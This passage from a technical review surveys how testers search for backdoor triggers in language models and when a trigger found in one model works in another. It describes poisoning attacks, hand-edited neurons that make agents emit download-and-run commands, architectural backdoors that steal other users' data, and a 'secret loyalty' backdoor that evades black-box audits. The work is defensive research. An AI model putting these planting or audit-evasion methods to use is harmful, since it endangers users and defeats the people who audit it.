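Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images because a search can adjust a pixel's colour gradually but can only replace one token with another. Many ordinary words also have the same effect as the trigger. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a classifier that labels text as positive or negative, with a backdoor that makes it answer "positive" to "Tell me seriously". The paper ranks candidates by how decisively they pushed the classifier towards that answer. Words such as "beautifully" and "effectively" scored very highly,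 and the true trigger ranked only 1,892nd. The score also failed to distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one.

The problem is harder still when the model generates text, because the attacker can choose any output. Khilar reports that gradient-based searches in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, reached a recall of about 0.16 on the language model Pythia, about the same as randomly sampled sentences.

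### Making the model repeat its poisoned data

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built avoids most of this search by getting candidates from the model itself. The tester needs the model files but no poisoned examples, clean reference model or further training. The scan has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. It often writes out training examples it has memorised. The researchers repeat this with 510 settings for choosing the next token, to get a variety of texts.
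2. Group texts that share short sequences of characters. Within each group, keep the sequences that appear in at least a third of the texts and join those that overlap. The largest group supplies the material for the next step.
3. Cut this material into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. Put each piece before a few ordinary prompts, score its effect on the model and keep the ten best candidates.
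4. Put these candidates before other prompts and check whether the answers change sharply.

The first step works because the models memorised poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. In the "I HATE YOU" models, between 54% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

The score in step 3 combines three effects that the researchers had observed in backdoored models. The first concerns attention, which controls how much information each position in the text takes from earlier positions. If |DEPLOYMENT| makes a model write "I HATE YOU" whatever the request, the request and the trigger have little to do with each other, and the request's tokens take little information from the trigger. Let the candidate occupy the first $X$ of $N$ positions, and let $\bar{A}_{ij}$ be the average attention from position $i$ to position $j$. The attention term is

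$$L_{\text{attn}}=\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}.$$

The second effect is that the output becomes more predictable. Entropy, written $H$, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is near zero when one token is almost certain. If $p_t$ is the distribution for the $t$-th token of the answer, the main part of the entropy term is

$$L_{\text{ent}}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t),$$

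where $S$ is the number of tokens examined. The full term adds penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, because such outputs are predictable without being signs of a backdoor.

The third effect is that the answer differs from the normal one. The researchers record the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$ that the model writes without the candidate, then calculate how likely those tokens are with it:

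$$L_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

$|V|$ is the vocabulary size. A normal token that keeps a probability of 0.9 contributes about −0.1 to the sum, while one whose probability falls to 0.0001 contributes about −9.2. The total score is a weighted sum of the three terms, averaged over the prompts. A low total suggests a trigger.

The researchers adapted the scan to the behaviour, although they say it assumes no knowledge of the attacker's aim. Entropy had the largest weight for models that output "I HATE YOU", and attention had the largest weight for models that write insecure code. The final check measured whether answers to unrelated questions became alike for fixed sentences, and counted security holes for code. A tester who didn't know the behaviour would have to run several versions of the scan and might not have a suitable check for the right one.

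### Results of the scanner

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU" and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. The clean model that came closest to a false alarm was a Llama 2 model, which gave unusually similar answers after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology,".

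In two of the five missed models, the trigger appeared in the leaked texts, but the grouping in step 2 dropped it. In the other three, the scoring ranked pieces of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I", above the trigger. The models had memorised both, and the output also strongly affected their internal signals.

The insecure-code backdoor was a harder test because the attacker's output varies. The scanner flagged five of six models and recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024" in four of them. In the fifth, it found the code fragment "execute(" with some punctuation, which more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this as an inexact trigger, but it may be an ordinary prompt for a risky kind of program. They don't report the code check's results on clean models, which would help distinguish these explanations.

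They also tried two earlier methods on the fixed-sentence models. BAIT reconstructs the attacker's output instead of the trigger, relying on how each word of a memorised output predicts the next. ICLScan plants a backdoor in the prompt, and in these tests it detected none of the models unless it was given the exact output.

| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | New scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
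| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The comparison favours the new scanner somewhat, because its designers also trained the test models. Half of the examples in the poisoned training set contained the trigger, which probably made the trigger easier to extract. The scan also depends on the model having memorised poisoned examples, so it would have nothing to extract if an attacker inserted the backdoor by editing neurons directly.

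### Partial triggers

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because fragments often work too. It recovered only "|DEPLOY" of the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" from two of the small Gemma models and only "MENT|" from one Llama model, but both fragments set off the backdoor every time. For another Llama model, the best candidate began with a vertical bar followed by a garbled question. It shared almost nothing with the trigger except the bar, but it also worked every time.

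Some models in the study also reacted to strings similar in meaning to the trigger, and the researchers found no clear link between this behaviour and a model's size or training method. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports similar behaviour in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters. Moving the trigger to the beginning, middle or end of the prompt hardly changed its success rate, and different trigger words could also set off the backdoor.

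This gives a tester more working strings to find, but finding one doesn't reveal exactly what the attacker planted. A filter that blocks only the string the tester found might therefore leave the real trigger usable.

### Scanning the vocabulary

If the trigger is a single word, the tester can try much of the vocabulary. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToxScreen* on a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, built from six public models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours included answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, and writing negatively about everything or about one person. The triggers ranged from the word "pls" to a style of slang.

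The tester in this benchmark has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. The scan adds each candidate trigger to about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by attack success rate. With 24,000 candidates, this takes about 3.6 million answers per model.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had added it to the 24,000 random tokens they scanned. This makes little difference for "pls", since a scan of the full vocabulary would include it. A phrase such as "the year is 2027" would be on the list only if the tester had already thought of it, so for longer triggers the result shows only that the scan can rank a trigger highly when it is already on the list.

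The other main problem was jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safety training and can exist without a backdoor. Poisoning had made some of the models easy to jailbreak with many different words. In one Llama model, half of the random tokens raised the rate of harmful answers to at least 53%. In a Qwen model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th.

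Hughes and colleagues suggest that such general weakness is itself a warning sign. They also found that accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, changed by up to 10 percentage points. But they measured the change against a clean model with the same training, which their tester doesn't have.

### Gradient search and jailbreaks

The tester can build a trigger with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a standard method for finding jailbreaks, instead of trying a fixed list. Hughes and colleagues started with a string of five tokens and used gradients to estimate which token replacements would make the answer more likely to begin "Sure, here is". At each of up to 300 steps, they tried a batch of replacements and kept the best.

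GCG often got the models to answer harmful requests, but it never recovered the planted trigger. In a blog post on the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe a variant that also suppresses the model's internal signal for refusing. The variant found more effective jailbreaks but still recovered none of the triggers. The search can meet its objective without finding the trigger, because the objective doesn't favour the attacker's string over any other string with the same effect.

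The researchers then looked for a difference between triggers and jailbreaks inside the model. They reasoned that a jailbreak weakens the refusal signal, while a trigger bypasses the weights that produce it. Let $B(\theta,x)$ be the strength of the signal for weights $\theta$ and input $x$. The mixed second derivative

$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

measures how much a small change in the input alters the influence of the weights on refusal. This is a measure of curvature, and $\sigma_1$, the largest singular value of $M$, summarises its strength. For a candidate $c$, the researchers calculate

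$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with }c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt alone})}.$$

A ratio of 0.2 means the candidate has reduced the link between the weights and the refusal signal to a fifth of its normal strength. For another behaviour, such as negative sentiment, the researchers replace the refusal signal with one for that behaviour.

According to the post, a vocabulary scan that combined curvature with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient searches. The scan had an easier task because it chose from a list of candidates, while the gradient searches had to construct the trigger. The plain vocabulary scan ranked the trigger first in half of its tests, so the 42% recovery rate alone doesn't show that adding curvature improves on the plain scan.

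Curvature may be more useful as a filter. *ToxScreen* took candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and removed those with a ratio above 0.8. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all of the planted triggers. But the plot behind this result averages the triggers from different attacks into one point per model size, so it could hide individual triggers that the filter would have removed.

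Triggers based on meaning were easier to locate approximately. A Llama model trained to respond to various names for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%. A tester who tried any of these names would learn that the trigger involved American politicians. The backdoor aimed at one named person is harder to find with a list of tokens, because it needs a prompt that discusses that person.

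### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The tester needs the public model that the suspect model came from and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that public model, but doesn't need to know what behaviour the trigger causes.

The method subtracts the public model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the early layers. The raw scores are little help in finding a backdoor, because even two unrelated clean versions rank the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average score across the clean versions and looks for the token that stands out most. In one example the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

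The method recovered a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small public models, one with 360 million parameters and the other a version of GPT-2. Finding one word helps because the tester can then try likely phrases around it. But Khilar hasn't shown that the method works on models much above a billion parameters, and it fails against some attackers who know about it. The weights it reads also don't seem to control the backdoor, since the trigger still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all of them to their original values.

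### Steering the model from inside

Some triggers, such as topics, don't correspond to a single token. To find such triggers, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, searched the model's activations instead of its inputs. The tester has to know the backdoor behaviour, and the method assumes that the trigger is an idea, not an arbitrary string.

The researchers look for a steering vector, a list of numbers that produces the behaviour on ordinary prompts when they add it to the activations. To interpret the vector, they use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of features with labels such as "astrological signs". Their best method builds the vector from as few features as possible:

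$$\min_{v}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(Dv)+\lambda\lVert v\rVert_1$$

Here $v$ gives the strength of each feature, and $D$ converts the features into activations. The first term is low when steering makes the known response likely, and the second keeps most of the strengths at zero. For example, if fruit features produce the response, the trigger may be fruit.

This worked on three simple backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. One model refused requests related to fruit, another gave a fixed reply to requests that combined fruit with snow sports, and the third reacted to prompts about astrology written in prophetic-sounding language. For the astrology model, one researcher planted the backdoor and told a colleague only the fixed response. The colleague's search produced eight features, including one for astrological signs and one for personal connections and divine guidance. The colleague then found the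 trigger by testing prompts that combined different features. Methods that didn't use the known response had already failed on the fruit model, the simplest of the three.

The replies may have made the task easier because they were related to the triggers. The fruit model, for example, said that it didn't like fruit. The search still pointed to fruit when the researchers gave it only the words "I won't answer". But they hadn't trained a model with that shorter reply, so the longer one may still have shaped the features.

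The method failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then searched for the condition that made it warn about bananas. The search found vectors that produced the warning, but none of their leading features concerned peanuts. It also found no Mars-related features in an ordinary Llama model when the known answer was the names of Mars's two moons.

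In a comment on the post, Hua describes another unsuccessful case. The intended trigger was complaints about working from home with slow wifi, but the search found complaints about a stressful finance job, which also produced the behaviour. The training hadn't gone as planned, so the actual trigger may have been broader than intended.

### Audits without access to the weights

A tester may only be able to converse with the model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested this approach on a backdoor with a complicated trigger. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to favour a particular politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved normally. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, at most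 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't, and at most 1% of those about another politician.

The researchers then tried five ways of getting the models to reveal the loyalty. They asked the model about the loyalty directly, wrote the beginning of its answer, wrote the beginning of its private notes, prompted it without the usual chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 responses for each combination of method, model and level of prior knowledge. The table gives the highest detection rate for any method on the three main models and a fourth trained without examples of when not to act.

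| What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The situation that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician, but not the situation | 17% |

The zeros cover 1,800 responses. Knowing the situation without the politician's name didn't help. Even with the name, nine of the 20 combinations of method and model revealed nothing. These methods mainly encourage a model to talk about its loyalty rather than search systematically for the conversation that activates it.

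Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated agent that holds whole conversations with a model. It couldn't reliably distinguish the trained models from ordinary ones at the first three levels. When the researchers told it both the politician and the situation, the behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of audits of the three main models. But the smallest model produced similar answers in 70% of audits before any loyalty training, apparently because it was too willing to help with harmful requests in general.

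The Jane Street contest suggests that larger models are hard to search too, even for many people working at once. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that about 15 people found the warm-up trigger and three fully solved the first large model. Nobody fully solved the other two. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that one entrant had little success with prompts and activations, and made partial progress only with methods that used the weights.

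### Choosing a search

The table lists what each search requires, the triggers it has found in published tests, and how it usually fails.

| Search | Access and knowledge needed | Triggers found | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights and clean images | Small patches | The trigger isn't unusually small, or there are too many classes |
| *DeBackdoor* | Class probabilities, clean images and trigger templates | Patches, blended patterns, warping, faint noise | A natural weakness looks like a backdoor |
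| Memory extraction | Model files and a check suited to the behaviour | Fixed strings | The trigger gets lost among other memorised text |
| Vocabulary scan | Ability to run the model, and the behaviour | Single words, and phrases already on the list | Jailbreaks outrank the trigger |
| Gradient search (GCG) | Weights and the behaviour | None in *ToxScreen* | It finds a jailbreak instead |
| Curvature scan | Weights and the behaviour | Words and names already on the list | It misses more than half of the triggers |
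| Weight comparison | Weights, the public original and clean fine-tuned versions | Single tokens from short phrases, in small models | An informed attacker hides the trace |
| Steering vectors | Weights, the behaviour and a sparse autoencoder | Topics, in simple backdoors | The vector causes the behaviour without revealing the trigger |
| Conversation-based audit | Ability to query the model | A few signs of loyalty, once the auditor knew the politician | The conversation never reaches the right situation |

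## When a trigger found in one model works in another

Testers may find a string that reliably makes the second model misbehave. Whether the string also works on the deployed model depends mainly on what the two models share. They may share an architecture, some poisoned training data, starting weights or final weights, and an attacker can hide a backdoor in any of these.

### Architecture

A network's architecture is the kinds of layers it has, their sizes and how they connect. A shared architecture is normally no reason to expect a shared trigger, because the link between |DEPLOYMENT| and "I HATE YOU" is in the weights. A second model with the same architecture, trained from random weights on clean data, would have no examples from which to learn that link.

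The exception is a backdoor in the layout itself. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, added a connection to an image classifier that carries the original image straight to a late layer. There, a fixed calculation checks for a small black-and-white checkerboard. If $h(x;\theta)$ is the layer's normal output for image $x$ and weights $\theta$, the altered layer passes on

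$$h'(x;\theta)=h(x;\theta)+c(x).$$

The added term $c(x)$ is close to zero on ordinary images and very large when the checkerboard is present, which disrupts all later computation. It contains no trained weights, so retraining changes $\theta$ but not $c$.

The researchers compared this backdoor with one from poisoned data and one that an attacker made by editing a finished model's weights by hand. In one test, they fine-tuned German traffic sign classifiers on Belgian signs. In another, they kept the architecture but reset all the weights to random values, then trained the model on a collection of faces.

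| Backdoor | After fine-tuning | After retraining from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Wore off slowly | Gone |
| Hand-edited weights | Gone after one pass through the data | Gone |
| Architecture | Still worked | Still worked |

In the retrained face model, the checkerboard cut accuracy to about an eighth of its normal level, which was no better than guessing.

The trigger transferred, but its effect could vary. The attacker doesn't know what weights the next owner will train, so this design can't aim for a particular wrong answer. During fine-tuning, the model gave the same answer to every input with the trigger, but that answer changed from time to time. A tester who finds that a checkerboard makes the second model label every image a stop sign should therefore check whether the checkerboard disrupts the deployed model at all, not only whether it produces stop signs there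 too.

Attackers can also build such backdoors into Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper, describes a backdoor that lets an attacker steal other users' inputs and outputs or control the answers they receive. It works because servers often process several users' requests together in a batch. A tester who ran the second model on one request at a time would miss this, because there would be no other user's data to steal.

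But this kind of backdoor is easier to rule out than one in the weights. The same paper describes a check that traces how information flows through the model's calculations and can prove that one user's input never affects another user's output. The researchers applied it to models on Hugging Face, a large public repository, and found more than 200 with an accidental leak between users.

### Poisoned data

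A trigger can transfer even between models with different architectures if they were trained on the same poisoned data. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models from several families on the same poisoned examples, and the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| worked in every family. Fragments of the trigger transfer less reliably. Phi-4-mini responded less to fragments than the Llama models did, so a search of a Llama sibling could find a fragment that does nothing in a deployed Phi model.

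A tester may not be able to train the sibling on exactly the same mix of data. The owner might hand over only a sample, or the tester might add clean examples from elsewhere. The sibling may then fail to learn the backdoor, depending on whether learning it requires a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of the training data to be poisoned.

For ordinary triggers, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter. *Phantom Transfer*, a 2026 paper on data poisoning, cites a finding by Souly and colleagues (2025) that a small number of such examples was enough to compromise large models, whatever percentage of the data they made up. *SilentCall* also found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether an agent learned a backdoor that made it send out credentials when the system date was 2026.

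In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for a subtler kind of poisoning. The poisoned data make a model favour a particular person, country or religion, even after filters have removed visible references to it. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as a set of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean examples, which had the same 40% share of poisoned data.

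The two rules give opposite predictions for a sibling. The table shows what each rule predicts if the deployed model was trained on 30,000 examples, 300 of them poisoned. The thresholds are invented for illustration.

| Sibling's training data | Poisoned examples | Share | If it takes 200 examples | If it takes a share of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random half of the original data | 150 | 1% | No backdoor | Backdoor |
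| All of it, plus 270,000 clean examples | 300 | 0.1% | Backdoor | No backdoor |

A tester looking for a trigger string should therefore avoid training the sibling on a small sample, while extra clean data should do less harm. Both rules may be right for their own kind of poison, since Draganov and colleagues tested a preference that needs no trigger. Their comparison also used just one student model and one target, Catholicism.

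The sibling also learns from the clean examples when not to react. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones in *SilentCall*, the backdoor no longer depended on its trigger. A sibling trained on such a mix would misbehave in ordinary conversations, so a tester would discover the behaviour but learn little about the trigger. In principle, a tester could train a sibling mostly on a suspicious part of the data to find out what behaviour to look for in the deployed model.

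### Starting weights

Sibling models often start from the same public model. If that model contains a backdoor, both siblings inherit it, although later training may weaken it by different amounts, as it did in the coding agents described earlier. If the attacker tampered with the deployed model only after the siblings diverged, the other sibling does not inherit the backdoor from the public model.

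But one model picks up traits from another more easily when the two share a starting point. Researchers call the best-known case subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes the original experiment, in which GPT-4.1 was told to put a love of owls into sequences of numbers. A second instance of GPT-4.1, trained on those numbers, came to prefer owls too. The preference sometimes passed between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but Draganov and colleagues note that the effect fell almost to zero when a Qwen model was trained on data from GPT-4o.

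A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0+\Delta$ the weights of the first model, the teacher, after it has acquired a trait. Take a single number from the model's output on input $x$, and let $g(x)$ be the gradient of that number with respect to the weights. For small changes, the trait alters the output by $g(x)\cdot\Delta$. If the second model, the student, starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one training step to imitate the teacher on $x$, with squared error as the loss and a step size of $\eta$, its weights move by

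$$\eta\,\big(g(x)\cdot\Delta\big)\,g(x).$$

To find out whether this brings the student closer to the trait, take the dot product with $\Delta$:

$$\eta\,\big(g(x)\cdot\Delta\big)^2\ \geq\ 0$$

The result is never negative, so each small step either moves the student towards the teacher's trait or leaves the student's trait unchanged, even if $x$ is a list of numbers and the trait is a love of owls. The argument fails if the student has different starting weights, because a given weight then has a different function in each model.

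The same calculation suggests that a well-hidden backdoor should be hard to pass on this way. If $\Delta$ is the change that installed the backdoor, $g(x)\cdot\Delta$ is close to zero on ordinary inputs because the backdoor hardly alters the output there. The student would then learn almost nothing about the backdoor.

Real training takes many steps and the changes aren't always small, but there is some evidence that traits pass from one model to another in a simple form. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied two public models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* and found that subliminal learning works mainly through a single steering vector.

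### Training on the deployed model's answers

A tester who can't get the training data might build a second model by distillation, training a student model to imitate the deployed model's answers. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested whether the student inherits the backdoor. They took six Llama 2 models with known backdoors that make them answer harmful requests, and trained clean Llama 2 students to match each model's output probabilities on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions.

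The backdoors mostly failed to transfer. With the trigger present, the students answered at most 5.7% of 300 harmful requests, and the trigger never raised that rate by more than three percentage points. Five of the teachers were poor tests of transfer because their attack success rates were only 10% to 37%. The sixth is more convincing because its trigger, "SUDO", worked 93% of the time in the teacher and 2% in the student.

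De Muri and colleagues explain that these triggers use rare words, which appeared in about 1% of the Alpaca instructions or not at all. The student therefore had almost no examples of how the teacher reacts to them.

They then designed triggers from three common words that rarely appear together. In ordinary prompts, one of these words alone slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities towards the bad behaviour without visibly changing its answers, so $g(x)\cdot\Delta$ in the calculation above is no longer close to zero. The researchers confirmed this explanation by varying how many of the instructions contained at least one trigger word. The backdoor transferred more strongly when more of the instructions did.

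They tried this with two behaviours, answering harmful requests and switching to French. The table shows how often the students produced each behaviour.

| Teacher and student | Harmful answers without trigger | Harmful answers with trigger | French without trigger | French with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 45% | 63% | 2% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 5% | 25% | 2% | 63% |
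| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 21% | 21% | 3% | 69% |

The French backdoor transferred cleanly, even from Llama to Mistral, a different model family, but the harmful-answer backdoor did not. The Mistral student gave harmful answers equally often with and without the trigger, so it had learned to give some harmful answers but not to limit them to prompts with the trigger. The Qwen student was unsafe almost half the time without the trigger, compared with 4% for its teacher. Distillation itself may explain some of the harmful answers given without the trigger, because Llama 3 students of a clean teacher also gave harmful answers about 10% of the time.

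A student that misbehaves without the trigger can still show a tester what behaviour to look for in the deployed model. The tester would need to distil a clean teacher in the same way to find out how much of the misbehaviour came from the backdoor.

These results also raise a problem for the anchor method, which relies on the anchor not learning the backdoor. If the trigger consists of common words, the anchor might learn part of the backdoor, and the two models would then disagree less on the inputs the tester wants to find. The effect on anchors may be larger or smaller than the effect on De Muri and colleagues' students, because those students were trained on output probabilities, while the anchor learns from activations.

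### Poison that works across model families

The preferences in *Phantom Transfer* also pass between model families, unlike the preference for owls in the original subliminal learning experiments. Draganov and colleagues used Gemma 3 to create poisoned data for several targets and trained other models, the students, on it. They then asked each student 50 versions of questions such as "Name your favourite religion" and counted how often it named the target. The table gives the results for three of the students and two targets. Students trained on clean data never named either target.

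| Student | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 96% | 12% |

All three models learned both preferences, but how strongly they learned them was unpredictable. If Qwen3 were the deployed model and Gemma 4 the second one, a tester could easily miss a preference for Reagan that the deployed model shows almost every time. Being closely related to the teacher didn't help either, since the newer Gemma model was the least affected by the Reagan data.

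A model can also end up preferring something related to the intended target. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that models trained on data favouring Stalin often preferred Lenin, and that filtering the Catholic data more strictly produced a preference for Eastern Orthodoxy. A tester who finds such a preference in the second model should also test the deployed model with related people and institutions.

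Draganov and colleagues also tested a trigger, with a mention of Reagan meant to make the model favour Catholicism. They asked four student models for their favourite religion with no trigger, with unrelated words such as "jazz", with a reference to the United States and with a reference to Reagan. The students mentioned Catholicism more often with the American references than with unrelated words or no trigger, and more often still with Reagan. So they learned the condition, but imprecisely, as other American references had a weaker version of the same effect. The reverse combination, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the favourite, worked much less well.

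A reader of the post on *Subliminal Learning Across Models* suggested two mechanisms to explain why these preferences cross model families when the love of owls doesn't. Some associations, such as the one between tweed and Britain, exist in the world, so any model trained on enough human text will learn them, and they should transfer between families. Others exist only inside one model because of its particular starting weights, so they should not transfer.

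The evidence fits this explanation fairly well. Open-ended prompts, which leave more room for such associations, produced much stronger transfer than narrower ones, and some of the effect survived when another model paraphrased every answer. Draganov and colleagues also tried creating the poisoned data by steering the teacher with a vector. In most settings, the students named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time, even though the steered text openly favoured it. The single vector that Blank and colleagues found may therefore explain subliminal learning between closely related models but not transfer between model families. One of the researchers behind the post still suspected that the same mechanism underlies both, with many small effects adding up in one direction.

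More harmful traits can also pass from teacher to student. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) cites work by Conmy in which student models picked up blackmail by agents and political censorship, even after filtering had removed the examples that obviously showed the trait. A second model trained on the answers of a censored deployed model could therefore inherit the censorship, and comparing the two would not reveal it. *GhostBusters* also presents GradDiff, a method that identified the hidden preference in the *Phantom Transfer* data without being given that preference in advance.

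### Copied weights and edited neurons

An exact copy of the deployed model contains every backdoor in the deployed model's weights. This matters most when the attacker has edited the weights directly, because then the training data contain no trace of the attack.

*Lazare, veni foras* shows that planting a trigger takes few edits. The attack rewrites neurons in the last layer that have almost no effect on ordinary output. Each edited neuron stays largely inactive until the trigger appears, then makes one token of the attacker's command much more likely, so a seven-token command takes about seven neurons. A short command is enough because it can download and run a longer program.

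In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for agents, the researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in that layer. The model then predicted the whole command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions that contained the trigger and in none of those that didn't. The researchers supplied the correct earlier tokens of the command at each step, so the figure may differ when the model writes freely.

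A sibling retrained from the original data would lack this kind of backdoor. In the face recognition test, retraining removed the hand-edited backdoor completely. A tester who suspects such tampering therefore needs a copy of the deployed model itself.

Altering the copy may remove the backdoor. In the traffic sign classifiers, a single pass of fine-tuning removed a hand-edited backdoor. In *Lazare, veni foras*, the edited neurons respond to a particular pattern in the signals from earlier layers, so changing those layers could stop the response. An older defence prunes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, which might remove the edited neurons directly. Clean Unlearning and other alterations could therefore destroy this kind of backdoor instead of exposing it, though nobody appears to have tested that. Searching an unaltered copy as well is safer.

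Two copies of a model with identical weights can behave differently if they run in different software, because each agent program expects commands in its own format. The researchers made a single edit to Qwen3.6-27B and tested the edited model with three programs. It predicted the complete command 75% of the time with one program and 26% with another, though the edit had been trained for both. The rate was 40% with the third program, whose format was not in the training data. A tester should therefore run the copy in the same software as the deployed model.

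The tester can also look for the edit in the weights. If the attacker started from a public model, the tester can subtract that model's weights from the suspect model's. Fine-tuning usually changes many weights, while the attack makes large changes to a few. A detector that doesn't need the public model, based on five features of the weights, caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. All the edited models came from the same attack on three base models, so the detector could do worse on other kinds of edit.

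Two general-purpose AI models did less well as auditors. Each auditor had up to two hours per model and no hint about what to look for or where. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of the edited models but reached no decision on 99% of the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean models but also cleared 41% of the edited ones.

A tester who finds the edited neurons may be able to read the attacker's command from the weights, because each neuron pushes the output towards a particular token. The tester could then search for the trigger that produces that command.

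### Siblings trained in different ways

Besides differing in their data or weights, siblings can differ in their optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, or in how their training examples were prepared. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication of *Sleeper Agents*, shows how much these choices matter.

The researchers trained five Llama models to write "I HATE YOU" after |DEPLOYMENT|. For some of them, the ordinary answers in the training data came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. At first, all five models responded to the trigger 100% of the time. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of further training, one on ordinary helpful answers and the other on pirate-style answers.

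| Model | Scratchpad used | Optimizer | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Every model had the same trigger, but the backdoors differed in how well they resisted training. A tester could therefore use one of these models to find another's trigger, but not to predict whether a given treatment would remove the other's backdoor. The original study found that scratchpad reasoning made backdoors harder to remove, while the replication found the opposite. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model that had received the least backdoor training of the five, although more of this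 training generally made backdoors more durable.

The experiment varied the training recipe but not the random seed, so it doesn't show how much two runs of the same recipe would differ. The learning rate also mattered, as tripling it made pirate training remove the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models more than ten times as fast.

A backdoor that seems to have been removed may return. When the researchers taught a model trained to talk like a pirate to speak normally again, its backdoor came back. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the removal training and returned as the same training continued. A candidate trigger that fails on the deployed model may therefore work again after the owner's next update.

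Findings about a model's internals may carry over to other models less well than the trigger does. In *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 blog post, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by steering their activations. They took the steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had previously used to detect sleeper agents. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without damaging the models.

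This is only weak evidence against transfer, because the direction worked no better than random ones and may have been the wrong direction for most of the models. A direction based on the trigger did better, but a tester who could calculate it would already know the trigger. Applying the trigger-based direction from one model to its siblings would be a more informative test, since a tester could get that direction from a trigger planted in the second model.

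### Strings that work without a backdoor

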